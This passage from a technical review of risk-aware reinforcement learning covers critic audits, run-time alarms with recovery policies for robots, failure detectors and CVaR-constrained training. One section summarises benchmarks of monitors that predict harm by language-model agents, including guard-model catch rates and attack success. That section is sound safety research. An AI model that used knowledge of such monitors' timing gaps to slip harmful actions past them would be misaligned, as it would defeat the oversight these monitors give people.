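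Averaging the five critics gave a lower refuted share than a single member did, but barely lower than an ordinary QR-DQN agent did, and in Seaquest the share was higher. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in the ensemble's Breakout states and none in the other games. Eight is again the smallest number the correction allows, here for 147 states. Averaging did not use the members' disagreement. In the closest test of disagreement, which used the separately trained agents, disagreement separated refuted from unrefuted predictions no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

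The third repair was recalibration, in which Prasad used isotonic regression to map predicted excess to measured excess, then applied the map to held-out states. In RiskyGrid, the corrected predictions kept 99% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, the refuted share fell to between 11% and 37%, but only because the map shrank the top predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and none of them still indicated a real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the critics are uninformative rather than miscalibrated. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because even a perfect critic would predict almost no trade-offs in a game that has almost none.

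Prasad also trained the critics directly on rollout returns from some of the audited states. On held-out states, the distance between predicted and real distributions fell from 2.13 to 1.12, so the networks can represent the real distributions better than they normally do. But the refuted share on those states rose from 25% to 33%. The excess is a small difference between two large predictions, so it can become less accurate even when both predictions improve.

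### Other evidence

No one seems to have independently replicated the audit. Prasad extended it to full-size Atari, using one existing QR-DQN agent per game. The test refuted all 14 top-ranked predictions in Breakout and two of 14 in Seaquest. These agents had trained without the random action repeats that the audit added, so Prasad doesn't count the result as a replication. An attempt to train new agents with the repeats ran out of computing budget before the agents played well.

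The nearest outside check is in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026), which compares critics on four simulated robot tasks. They measured how far each critic's distribution was from real returns, after removing any error in the mean, and divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A critic that predicted a single number with no spread would score 1. IQN scored 0.73 and 1.05 on two tasks, but 3.99 and 10.36 on the other two, where its distribution was much further from the real returns than a single number would have been. Their own critic scored between 0.43 and 2.25. These scores cover whole distributions and don't measure trade-offs between actions.

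Haußmann and Kandemir also found the opposite error. In a small test problem with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe two steps ahead, critics that represent a distribution with 128 equally weighted points got that probability wrong by a factor of more than 100. Each point represents 0.8% of the probability, which is more than 0.5%, so the catastrophe disappears from the estimate, as it does with too few quantiles.

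A good score doesn't rule out errors of either kind. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026), one training objective could make the learned distribution collapse while its mean stayed close to the means learned by critics that fitted the distribution well.

Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible reason why the games contain so few trade-offs. They prove that as an agent makes decisions more often, the return distributions of its actions become indistinguishable, because each action lasts for less time before the policy takes over again. In a broad class of problems, the distance between the distributions shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the time between decisions. The theory assumes continuous motion,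 so it applies only loosely to a grid game and more closely to a robot that acts 50 times per second. For such a robot, two manoeuvres may differ in risk far more than two single actions do.

Prasad names two calibrated methods that the audit did not cover. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) put conformal intervals around predicted returns and report much better coverage than standard distributional critics. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) add calibrated uncertainty estimates to a quantile-based DQN. A method with better coverage could still fail the audit, because the intervals for two actions can be wide enough to contain both real returns and still rank the actions wrongly.

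### Auditing a cost critic

Nobody has yet published this audit for a critic trained on costs. The processor time for all the MinAtar and RiskyGrid work costs under $9, but the audit needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state. A physical robot can't be restarted this way, and an audit in simulation inherits any errors in the simulator.

Tests of rare costs also need more rollouts. If an action leads to a fall one time in 1,000, there is a 14% chance that 2,000 rollouts contain no fall, and the second test could then reject a critic whose risk estimate is exactly right. With 10,000 rollouts, that chance drops below 0.01%. A designer should also add a test for predictions that are too low, and choose some states for audit because falls have happened near them, whatever the critic predicts there.

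## Using the estimate as an alarm or an action filter

The simplest way to use a risk estimate is to leave the trained policy unchanged and respond when the estimate is high while the agent runs. The system can warn a person, block or correct the policy's next action, or hand control to a separate recovery policy.

A warning is the easiest response to build, but a person needs time to react to it and will start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Pausing the robot gives more time to respond, but only if the robot can safely stay still. This is usually true of a robot arm but not of a humanoid in the middle of a flip.

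An action filter compares candidate actions within a single step, so its predictor has to take the action as an input. A predictor that takes only the state gives every candidate the same score. Ju, Peters and Arenz use their receding-horizon critic this way to correct a walking robot's actions. A filter also needs a fallback for states where every available action looks dangerous, and a recovery policy can provide one. A predictor that takes only the state is enough to trigger the switch to that policy, because the switch depends only on which policy should be in control.

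### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues combined the filter and the switch in 2020. At each step, a task policy trained only on reward proposes an action, and the critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent instead takes an action from a recovery policy trained to minimize the same estimate.

Both the critic and the recovery policy need examples of violations before the agent starts, so Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrained them on recorded violations, such as runs that steer straight at the nearest obstacle. In a task where a simulated arm must pull out one block without toppling the others, skipping this pretraining hurt performance much more than turning off all later updates. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of the usual 20,000.

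Blocking actions creates a problem for the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy turns left instead and the agent stays safe. If the task policy's training data contains only the left turn, the policy never learns what follows from proposing to drive forward and may keep doing so. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the outcome in that data as the result of the proposed action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely finished the task.

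Recovery RL reports a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times higher on a surgical robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. This means that most of the remaining violations happened because the alarm came too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough, rather than because the alarm never came.

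### Choosing the threshold

A designer can choose a threshold by testing candidates on held-out runs in which nobody intervened. The tests measure recall (the share of failures that an alarm precedes), the false-alarm rate (the share of safe moments, or safe runs, that set off the alarm) and the warning time (the gap between the alarm and the failure). Lowering the threshold improves recall and warning time but causes more false alarms, so designers usually set limits on some of these measures and optimise the rest.

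An alarm that comes too late to help should count as a miss, even if the average warning time looks long enough.

The false-alarm rate per run can be much higher than the rate per step. At a rate of 1% per step, 87% of safe 200-step runs would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Real errors come in clusters, which lowers that figure, but it will usually still be well above 1%.

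If the estimate is a calibrated probability, the threshold can be calculated directly from the costs. Suppose a fall costs 100, a recovery costs 2 in lost time, and recovery prevents 80% of falls. When the probability of a fall is p, intervening reduces the expected cost of falls by 80p, which exceeds the cost of recovery when p is above 0.025. Just above this threshold, about 39 in 40 alarms are false, but intervening still lowers the total expected cost.

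### DUGM-R: a frozen policy with a recovery policy

In *DUGM-R*, Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind for a small wheeled robot that drives among pedestrians in hospital corridors. The robot turns its laser scans into a grid map that marks obstacles and the places where moving ones may go next. The marked area widens as the motion estimate becomes less certain.

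They trained a driving policy, froze it, and ran it for 50,000 episodes with no recovery. They labelled each moment by whether a collision followed within 40 steps (4 seconds at ten steps per second) and trained a network on those labels. Because they weighted the two classes in the loss and did not recalibrate the output, they treat it as a risk score, not a probability.

Feng and colleagues considered only thresholds that gave at least 90% recall, at most 25% false alarms and an average warning of at least half a second. Among these, they preferred thresholds with fewer false interventions. They chose 0.634, which gave 90.0% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1.14% on held-out runs.

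Recall landed exactly on its 90% minimum. This rule tends to produce that result, because raising the threshold keeps reducing false alarms until it reaches one of the other limits. The 90% minimum therefore determined the threshold, and the 25% cap had no effect. Half a second of warning is also a weak requirement for a predictor with a 4-second horizon. A pedestrian moving at 0.7 metres per second, the top speed the map allows for, covers 35 centimetres in that time. Feng and colleagues don't report the average warning time at their chosen threshold.

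When the score reaches 0.634, the recovery policy takes over. The driving policy regains control only when the score falls to half that level, 0.317, which keeps the robot from switching back and forth between policies. The recovery policy is rewarded for lowering the risk score and penalized if the driving policy collides or runs out of time after regaining control.

The tests used 90 fixed tasks in a more detailed hospital simulation, then 24 runs per method on a real robot in eight unfamiliar places. In simulation, coming within about 10 centimetres of an obstacle counted as a collision. "Plain map" in the table is a map without motion estimates, and Nav2 MPPI is a conventional planner.

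| Test | Method | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Full map | 68.9% | 25.6% | 5.6% |
| Simulation | Full map + recovery | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Simulation | Plain map | 57.8% | 41.1% | 1.1% |
| Simulation | Plain map + recovery | 62.2% | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| Simulation | Nav2 MPPI | 35.6% | 3.3% | 61.1% |
| Real robot | Full map | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
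| Real robot | Full map + recovery | 83.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

With the full map, recovery cut simulated collisions from 23 to 12 and raised the number of completed tasks from 62 to 69. On the real robot, collisions fell from five to one, which is encouraging, but a difference at least that large would occur almost one time in five if recovery had no effect. Collision counts alone are not enough to judge a method, as the Nav2 MPPI row shows, because a robot that makes little progress can easily avoid collisions.

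If the 90% recall had carried over to the new simulation, the alarm would have sounded before about 21 of the original 23 collisions, yet the total fell only to 12. Either the predictor misses more collisions in unfamiliar surroundings, or recovery fails about half the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may take the robot into states unlike the predictor's training data, but they don't separate the two explanations. Counting the collisions that happened with the recovery policy in control, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, would help separate them.

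### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1.14% can still be wrong most of the times it sounds if collisions are rare. If 1 in 1,000 monitored moments precedes a collision, then in a million moments the alarm sounds at 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and at about 11,400 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are correct.

| Moments that precede a collision | Share of alarms that are correct |
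|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

This is the base-rate effect. To make half the alarms correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09%, about a thirteenth of its current value, without losing any recall.

As the policy improves, a smaller share of alarms is correct. If better driving cuts dangerous moments from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and the predictor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, that share falls from 44% to 7%. Published tests also tend to overstate how accurate alarms are, because researchers choose conditions that produce plenty of failures.

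A precision of 7% means about 14 alarms for each real danger. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. It is easily acceptable if the robot only slows down for a second, but if each alarm calls a nurse away from a patient, people will soon switch it off.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Much recent work on run-time alarms concerns robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. The alarm problem is much the same, except that failure usually means not completing the task. The main choice is whether to train the detector on recorded failures or to rely on signs that the policy is uncertain.

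*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduced FIPER, which needs no examples of failure. It combines two signals. The first is how unfamiliar an observation is. One network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on observations from successful runs, and its errors grow when the observations are new. The second signal is how scattered the policy's movements are when it generates many of them for the same observation. FIPER measures this scatter by entropy instead of variance, because two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, can produce high variance even when the policy is not uncertain.

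FIPER adds up each of its two signals over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both totals exceed their thresholds. The thresholds come from 50 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on real robots. Using only the latest reading instead of a window set off alarms in most successful runs. Using a running total from the start of the run made alarms late, mainly because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

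Across five tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag. The table shows how much the results depend on the alarm rule. Detection time is when the alarm sounded, as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
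|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | varies by step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both signals high | conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signals high | constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either signal high | constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either signal high | varies by step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

The headline version, in the top row, flags more than a third of successful runs. If one run in 20 fails, only 12% of its alarms are correct. Römer and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms, but only for the conformal-band and constant thresholds, not for the step-by-step threshold used in the headline version. Even the versions covered by the proof have false-alarm rates above the intended 1% to 10%, probably because the limit applies only to conditions like those of the calibration runs, and many tests deliberately changed the objects or their positions.

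A detection time of 0.30 is also a poor measure of warning time. It means the alarm went off 30% of the way through the longest allowed episode, but the robot may have dropped the object before that.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble for a later detector in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. The policies they study turn random noise into a movement through a series of small corrections. They fine-tune two copies of the policy on the same data in different random orders and measure how much the copies' corrections differ. Thresholds again come from successful runs alone, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

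This detector's balanced accuracy was 72% over three groups of tests, against 64% for the best alternative. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it caught roughly 63% of failures. The comparison included FIPER's two signals separately but not together, so it doesn't show whether this detector or FIPER is better. On the real robot, using four copies instead of two raised accuracy from 73% to 78%, but it also raised the added delay per decision from 89 to 251 milliseconds, and this delay reduces the warning time by the same amount.

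*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to train a detector, VLA-TuG. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLA-TuG is a small network that takes such a model's internal activations as input. An AI model labelled videos of 3,180 runs and marked the moment when each failed run went wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues train the detector only on data from before that moment, because later data would teach it to recognise runs that have already failed.

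The main score is the share of failures caught at or before the marked moment, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, VLA-TuG scored 39 to 48, while SAFE-LSTM, the strongest earlier learned detector, scored 30 to 51. The improvement of "up to 30%" in the abstract is the relative gain, from 30.1 to 39.0, on tasks that required a skill missing from the training data. On the real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM 25.1, so neither was much better than guessing.

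The method for choosing a threshold may be the more useful contribution. The designer sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detection, and the procedure either returns a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence or returns none. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. When it returned one, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for conformal methods that control only false alarms.

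Podolinsky and colleagues also convert the two limits into a minimum share of correct alarms, which ranged from 58% to 71%. This minimum depends on how often the policy fails, so it would be lower for a robot that fails less often than theirs.

| System | Trains on failures? | What sets the threshold | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | yes | a limit on estimated risk | none reported in seconds |
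| DUGM-R | yes | recall, false alarms and warning time | average warning of at least 0.5 s |
| VLA-TuG | yes | false alarms and early detection | share caught by the marked failure time |
| FIPER | no | successful runs | alarm 30% of the way through the episode limit |
| Two-copy ensemble | no | successful runs | a score that rewards earlier alarms |

Detectors that don't use failure labels are easier to set up, but they can flag new situations that the policy handles well and miss mistakes it makes with confidence. Detectors trained with labels can learn which situations end in failure, though only for the kinds of failure in their training data.

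### Predicting harm by language-model agents

Similar alarms exist for language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict harm from the steps that precede it. It contains 1,000 written action sequences in ethical and unethical pairs, and cuts the unethical ones off before the first openly unethical act. Human judges had an average F1 of 0.91. One general-purpose model, Gemma3-27B, had 0.84, but three models built as safety guardrails had only 0.18 to 0.26. The guardrails scored below the 0.67 that a monitor would get on such balanced pairs by always predicting harm.

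Waiting for more evidence makes prediction easier but leaves less time to act. In *JANUS* (2026), the average attack success rate fell from 28% when the guard model was given the first quarter of a run to 7% when it was given the whole run. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks a window for each harmful run, from the first step at which the risk is visible to the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. The paper's smaller monitor first intervened at that last step in 30% of harmful runs, one step before it in 29% and earlier than that in 20%. In the other 21%, it intervened too late or not at all.

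*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares warning an agent with blocking its actions. In both versions, a language model predicts the consequences of each action it checks. In digital office tasks, showing the prediction to the agent as advice improved compliance with safety rules for two models and reduced it for the other two. Blocking actions with a predicted violation improved compliance for all four, by 3 to 10 points, but used over six times as many tokens as running without predictions. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one of the four.

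Zhao and colleagues also found that safety gains could persist when they corrupted the predictions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

### Successful interventions look like false alarms

Once an alarm triggers interventions, it changes the data that designers use to judge it. Suppose an alarm sounds 100 times, the robot would have fallen in 80 of those cases, and the intervention prevents 72 of the falls. The log then contains 100 alarms and only 8 falls, so the alarm appears to have been right 8% of the time, although it was right 80% of the time.

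If a predictor that takes only the state is retrained on that log, it learns that these states lead to a fall 8% of the time. Its score drops below the threshold, and the alarm stops sounding. The robot then falls in 80% of cases again until enough new falls enter the data. Lipton and colleagues found a similar cycle in agents that forget the catastrophes they have learned to avoid.

The 8% correctly estimates the risk when recovery is available. It is suitable for checking the whole system against a cost budget, but deciding when recovery should start requires an estimate of the risk without it. Feng and colleagues avoid mixing the two by taking labels only from runs without recovery, which is easy in a simulator.

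Thananjeyan and colleagues' critic takes the action as an input and trains on the action that the agent actually carried out, so a safe outcome counts in favour of the recovery action and not the blocked one. This protection is only partial, because the critic gets no new evidence about what blocked actions would have done. Its estimates for them rest on the recorded violations and on similar actions. All its estimates also include the effect of later rescues, so they become too low if someone removes the recovery policy.

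On a physical robot, treating each takeover as a cut-off, like a time limit, avoids false labels but discards the most interesting cases. If a good simulator exists, it is better to recreate the state at the time of the alarm and let the original policy continue. Where a failure would do little harm, the designer can also ignore a small random share of alarms and count how many failures follow. No published work seems to measure how much this distortion matters in practice.

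### Keeping the predictor up to date

Each estimate applies to one policy, so the predictor becomes out of date when the policy changes. Feng and colleagues avoid this by freezing the policy, but this prevents the policy from learning further.

Retraining the predictor can take little time and money. Podolinsky and colleagues train theirs in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, and labelling costs about one cent per failed run. Collecting enough failed runs from the new policy is harder. Detectors that rely on uncertainty have an advantage because they need only 10 to 50 successful runs to set their thresholds, though the ensemble also needs a second copy of the new policy.

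An outdated predictor doesn't always reduce performance severely. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block task, performance fell only moderately when they stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy while the task policy kept learning, perhaps because toppling a block looks much the same whichever policy does it. A designer can check whether an old alarm still works by running the new policy in simulation, with the alarm on but unable to intervene, and comparing the alarm's recall and false-alarm rate with the original figures.

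Recovery can also cause this problem even when the driving policy stays frozen. It returns control in states that the driving policy would not have reached on its own, and the predictor has no data on what the driving policy does from there. The designer can fill that gap by collecting more runs that start from those states with recovery switched off.

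## Using the estimate to constrain training

A designer can also use the risk estimate during training, so that the finished policy avoids costly actions without needing an alarm. Most methods do this with a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight λ in SAC-Lagrangian.

### Putting a price on cost

The policy maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, and training updates λ repeatedly:

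λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

Here d is the cost budget and η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ grows while the policy is over budget. An option's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, so a larger λ penalizes cost more. Suppose a shortcut has an estimated reward of 10 and a cost of 12, and a detour has a reward of 7 and a cost of 4. At λ = 0.2 the shortcut scores higher (7.6 against 6.2), and at λ = 0.5 the detour does (5 against 4).

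Near the budget, the policy tends to alternate between staying within it and exceeding it. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute this partly to λ falling once the policy is within budget, which lets reward dominate and push the policy over budget again. A common remedy is a controller that also responds to how quickly the cost is changing and how long it has been over budget.

The update rule for λ compares the estimated cost with the budget d, so it needs the actual level of the cost, whereas choosing between actions requires only the difference between their costs. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a small error can push λ the wrong way. If the budget is 25 and the true cost is 26, an estimate of 24 will lower λ when it should rise.

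### Replacing the mean with CVaR

A tail-aware method replaces the estimated mean cost with CVaR. Actions A and B from the first section both have a mean cost of 10, so with λ = 0.1 both get a penalty of 1. With CVaR at level 0.1, A's penalty is still 1 but B's is 10. The policy will then choose B only if its reward is at least 9 higher than A's.

A limit on the mean also limits the tail, though loosely. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses the fact that when costs can't be negative, CVaR at level α is at most the mean divided by α. With a mean of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average up to 250. To guarantee that the worst tenth average within a budget of 25, the mean has to be 2.5 or less.

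A designer could therefore control the tail without a tail critic by setting a much lower limit on the mean, but this also rules out harmless policies. A mean limit of 2.5 forbids both A and B, and a mean limit of 25 allows both. Only a CVaR limit of 25 allows A and forbids B.

### Predicted tails and measured tails

The CVaR in the policy's objective must come from a critic, because updating the policy requires a separate estimate for each state and action. The CVaR that updates λ can come from the same critic or from the total costs of recent episodes.

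As the first section explained, a critic's cost-to-go differs from an episode's total cost. Keswani and colleagues use measured costs to set λ in their algorithm, SL-SAC, so that a critic that underestimates the tail can't also keep the penalty low. But measured tails are noisy and come from slightly older policies. If the record covers only ten episodes, CVaR at 0.1 is the highest of the ten costs.

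The table compares SL-SAC with two related algorithms, ORAC and OQ-SAC. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted to make OQ-SAC.

| Method | Cost term in the policy's objective | What sets λ | Costs reported for finished policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC | CVaR from several quantile critics | the critics' CVaR | means and tails |
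| SL-SAC | CVaR from one quantile critic | CVaR of recent episode costs | means only |
| OQ-SAC | CVaR from three quantile critics | the designer, once per task | means and tails |

### How the policy exploits the critic's errors

A policy that minimises estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 8 or 12. The chance that all ten estimates are 12 is 1 in 1,024, so the policy almost always chooses an action with an estimated cost of 8. The critic therefore usually underestimates the cost of the chosen action, even though its errors average zero over all actions.

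Wu and colleagues measured this effect in SAC-Lagrangian on two tasks. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes at various points in training and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, ran the same kind of check with 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in two other algorithms, including CPO. The policy explored high-cost states in search of reward because their estimated costs were too low.

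When the critic's estimates also set the penalty weight λ, underestimating the cost of a dangerous action both reduces the penalty for that action and lowers λ, which weakens penalties everywhere. Setting λ from measured costs fixes only the second problem. If the critic assigns a hazard a cost of zero, the penalty there is λ × 0, which stays zero however high λ rises. Meanwhile, the rising λ makes the policy more cautious wherever the critic does predict a cost, so the agent can lose reward without becoming safer.

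A tail critic gives the policy more errors to exploit, because it estimates the highest quantiles from the fewest examples. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) error across all quantiles. This bound is 1.4δ at α = 0.5 and 3.2δ at α = 0.1.

Most remedies deliberately raise the cost estimate. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues store unsafe states from recent episodes and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. They reduce this extra cost when the critic starts to overestimate. COX-Q drops the lowest cost quantiles, and the conservative and uncertain safety critics raise the estimate through the training loss.

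### The worst episodes of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether policies trained to limit mean cost are also safe in their worst episodes. They trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25. Only the PointGoal1 task has results for all five algorithms. Each row averages one to four training runs, and "worst tenth" is CVaR at 0.1 over 100 test episodes per run.

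| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
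| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

All nine rows are far over budget in their worst tenth, but eight are also over budget on average, so checking mean cost would have been enough to flag them. Only CPO stayed within budget on average, as in the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, and it barely did the task.

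*BCPPO* suggests how common that pattern is. Of its 175 trained policies, 18 met the budget on average but not in the tail. The count is rough because the study tested each policy for only 20 episodes and used the single highest cost as the tail. The cost was also artificial, the sum of penalties for large actions and extreme sensor readings.

### Stricter constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 single-seed training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

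- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts the worst violation ahead. In one version, the policy pursues reward only where that prediction is low, and elsewhere it minimises the violation.
- **Budget as an input (4 runs).** The policy observes what fraction of its budget remains. Once it has overspent, a penalty replaces its reward.
- **A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The critic predicts mean cost, but λ responds to the tail of the last ten episodes.
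- **A quantile critic (9 runs).** A critic with 32 quantiles supplies the CVaR for the policy's objective, and λ follows the measured tail.

None of them worked. As the constraints became stricter, return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two kinds were tried, that cost stayed between 200 and 420.

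Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so no penalty can make it avoid them and still reach the goal. That could explain the lost return but not the high cost that remained. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stayed at its starting point should incur little cost. The failed policies learned neither to earn the reward nor to stay safe in this easy way, which suggests a training problem as well as a difficult task. Critics that miss some hazards would produce the same pattern, but the study doesn't compare the critics' estimates with real costs.

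### OQ-SAC and the value of a tail critic

OQ-SAC did much better on running tasks with a speed limit. Its three cost critics have 16 quantiles each, and the policy's penalty averages the top four, which is CVaR at 0.25. While collecting data, it shifts each action slightly towards higher reward and lower cost, using optimistic estimates of both. The table gives return and worst-tenth cost, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

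| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC kept its worst tenth within budget in every run on three of the four tasks. On Walker2d, it did so in four of five runs, and the other run reached 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian kept its worst tenth within budget in every run on Ant and Walker2d.

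The comparison gives OQ-SAC an advantage because Tetteh and Fleming chose its λ separately for each task (20 to 30 for running), whereas WCSAC used a fixed λ of 5 on every task and SAC-Lagrangian had to learn its λ during training. OQ-SAC's λ stayed fixed, so its training did not use the budget.

The tail critic doesn't explain the result, because a variant that penalised mean cost with the same λ was safe in every run. Tetteh and Fleming trained this variant on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where its worst-tenth costs were 0 and 0.5. Its return on Hopper was 1,246, against 877 for the full method, but returns varied too much between runs for that difference to mean much. Every run was also safe when they kept the tail critic and removed the shift in exploration.

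The earlier limit on CVaR explains why the mean was enough. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4, and when the mean is below 2.5, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can't exceed 25 for any distribution. These runners can meet the speed limit in nearly every episode, so there is no choice like the one between A and B. In a single-seed test, lowering the mean-cost target also kept the worst-tenth cost below 25. With a target of 5 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had a worst-tenth cost of 0 on Hopper and a return of 1,000. On HalfCheetah, a target of 10 also gave a worst-tenth cost of 0, but the return was only 1,693.

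On four navigation tasks, no method was safe in the tail, and no average return exceeded 7. OQ-SAC's worst-tenth cost ranged from 204 to 468 and was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's on three of the four. On PointPush1, its mean cost was 20 and its worst tenth averaged 204, so nearly all of the cost came from a tenth of the episodes. (The paper gives the ratio as 10.2, but it can't exceed 10, so the difference must be due to rounding.)

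Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can often complete an episode with both low cost and high return. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes of one OQ-SAC policy were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% were within budget. These results describe the policies they found and may not show what is possible on each task.

At least one method controlled the tail in every running task, and none did in any navigation task, so the evidence can't separate the type of task from the outcome. Tetteh and Fleming tried to vary difficulty within one task by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, but with two hazards it was 116 and the robot earned no reward. They trained only one policy per setting and kept λ at 0.06 throughout, so the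 test doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have made the easier versions safe.

Most results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate averages only ten episodes. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 500, that episode alone adds 50 to the estimate, which is twice the budget.

### ORAC: better exploration with a tail constraint

Tail constraints can make an agent so cautious that it explores too little to find a good safe policy. McCarthy and colleagues designed ORAC to fix this. During data collection, ORAC shifts actions towards those with high optimistic estimates of reward and low optimistic estimates of tail cost. The finished policy doesn't use this shift.

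The first test is a maze that shows what a tail critic can add. A short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a longer path always has a cost of 4. When the guard appears 10% of the time, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8. It is quicker and has a lower mean cost, so no limit on mean cost could make an agent prefer the long path. CVaR at 0.05 is 20 for the short path and 4 for the long one, so only the long path meets the test's CVaR limit of 5.

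SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in all ten runs. WCSAC found the long path in three runs and otherwise got stuck without taking either path. ORAC found the long path in eight runs. With a 15% chance of a guard, WCSAC found the long path in six runs and ORAC in all ten. McCarthy and colleagues had added a small bonus in one corner of the maze to encourage agents to explore the long path.

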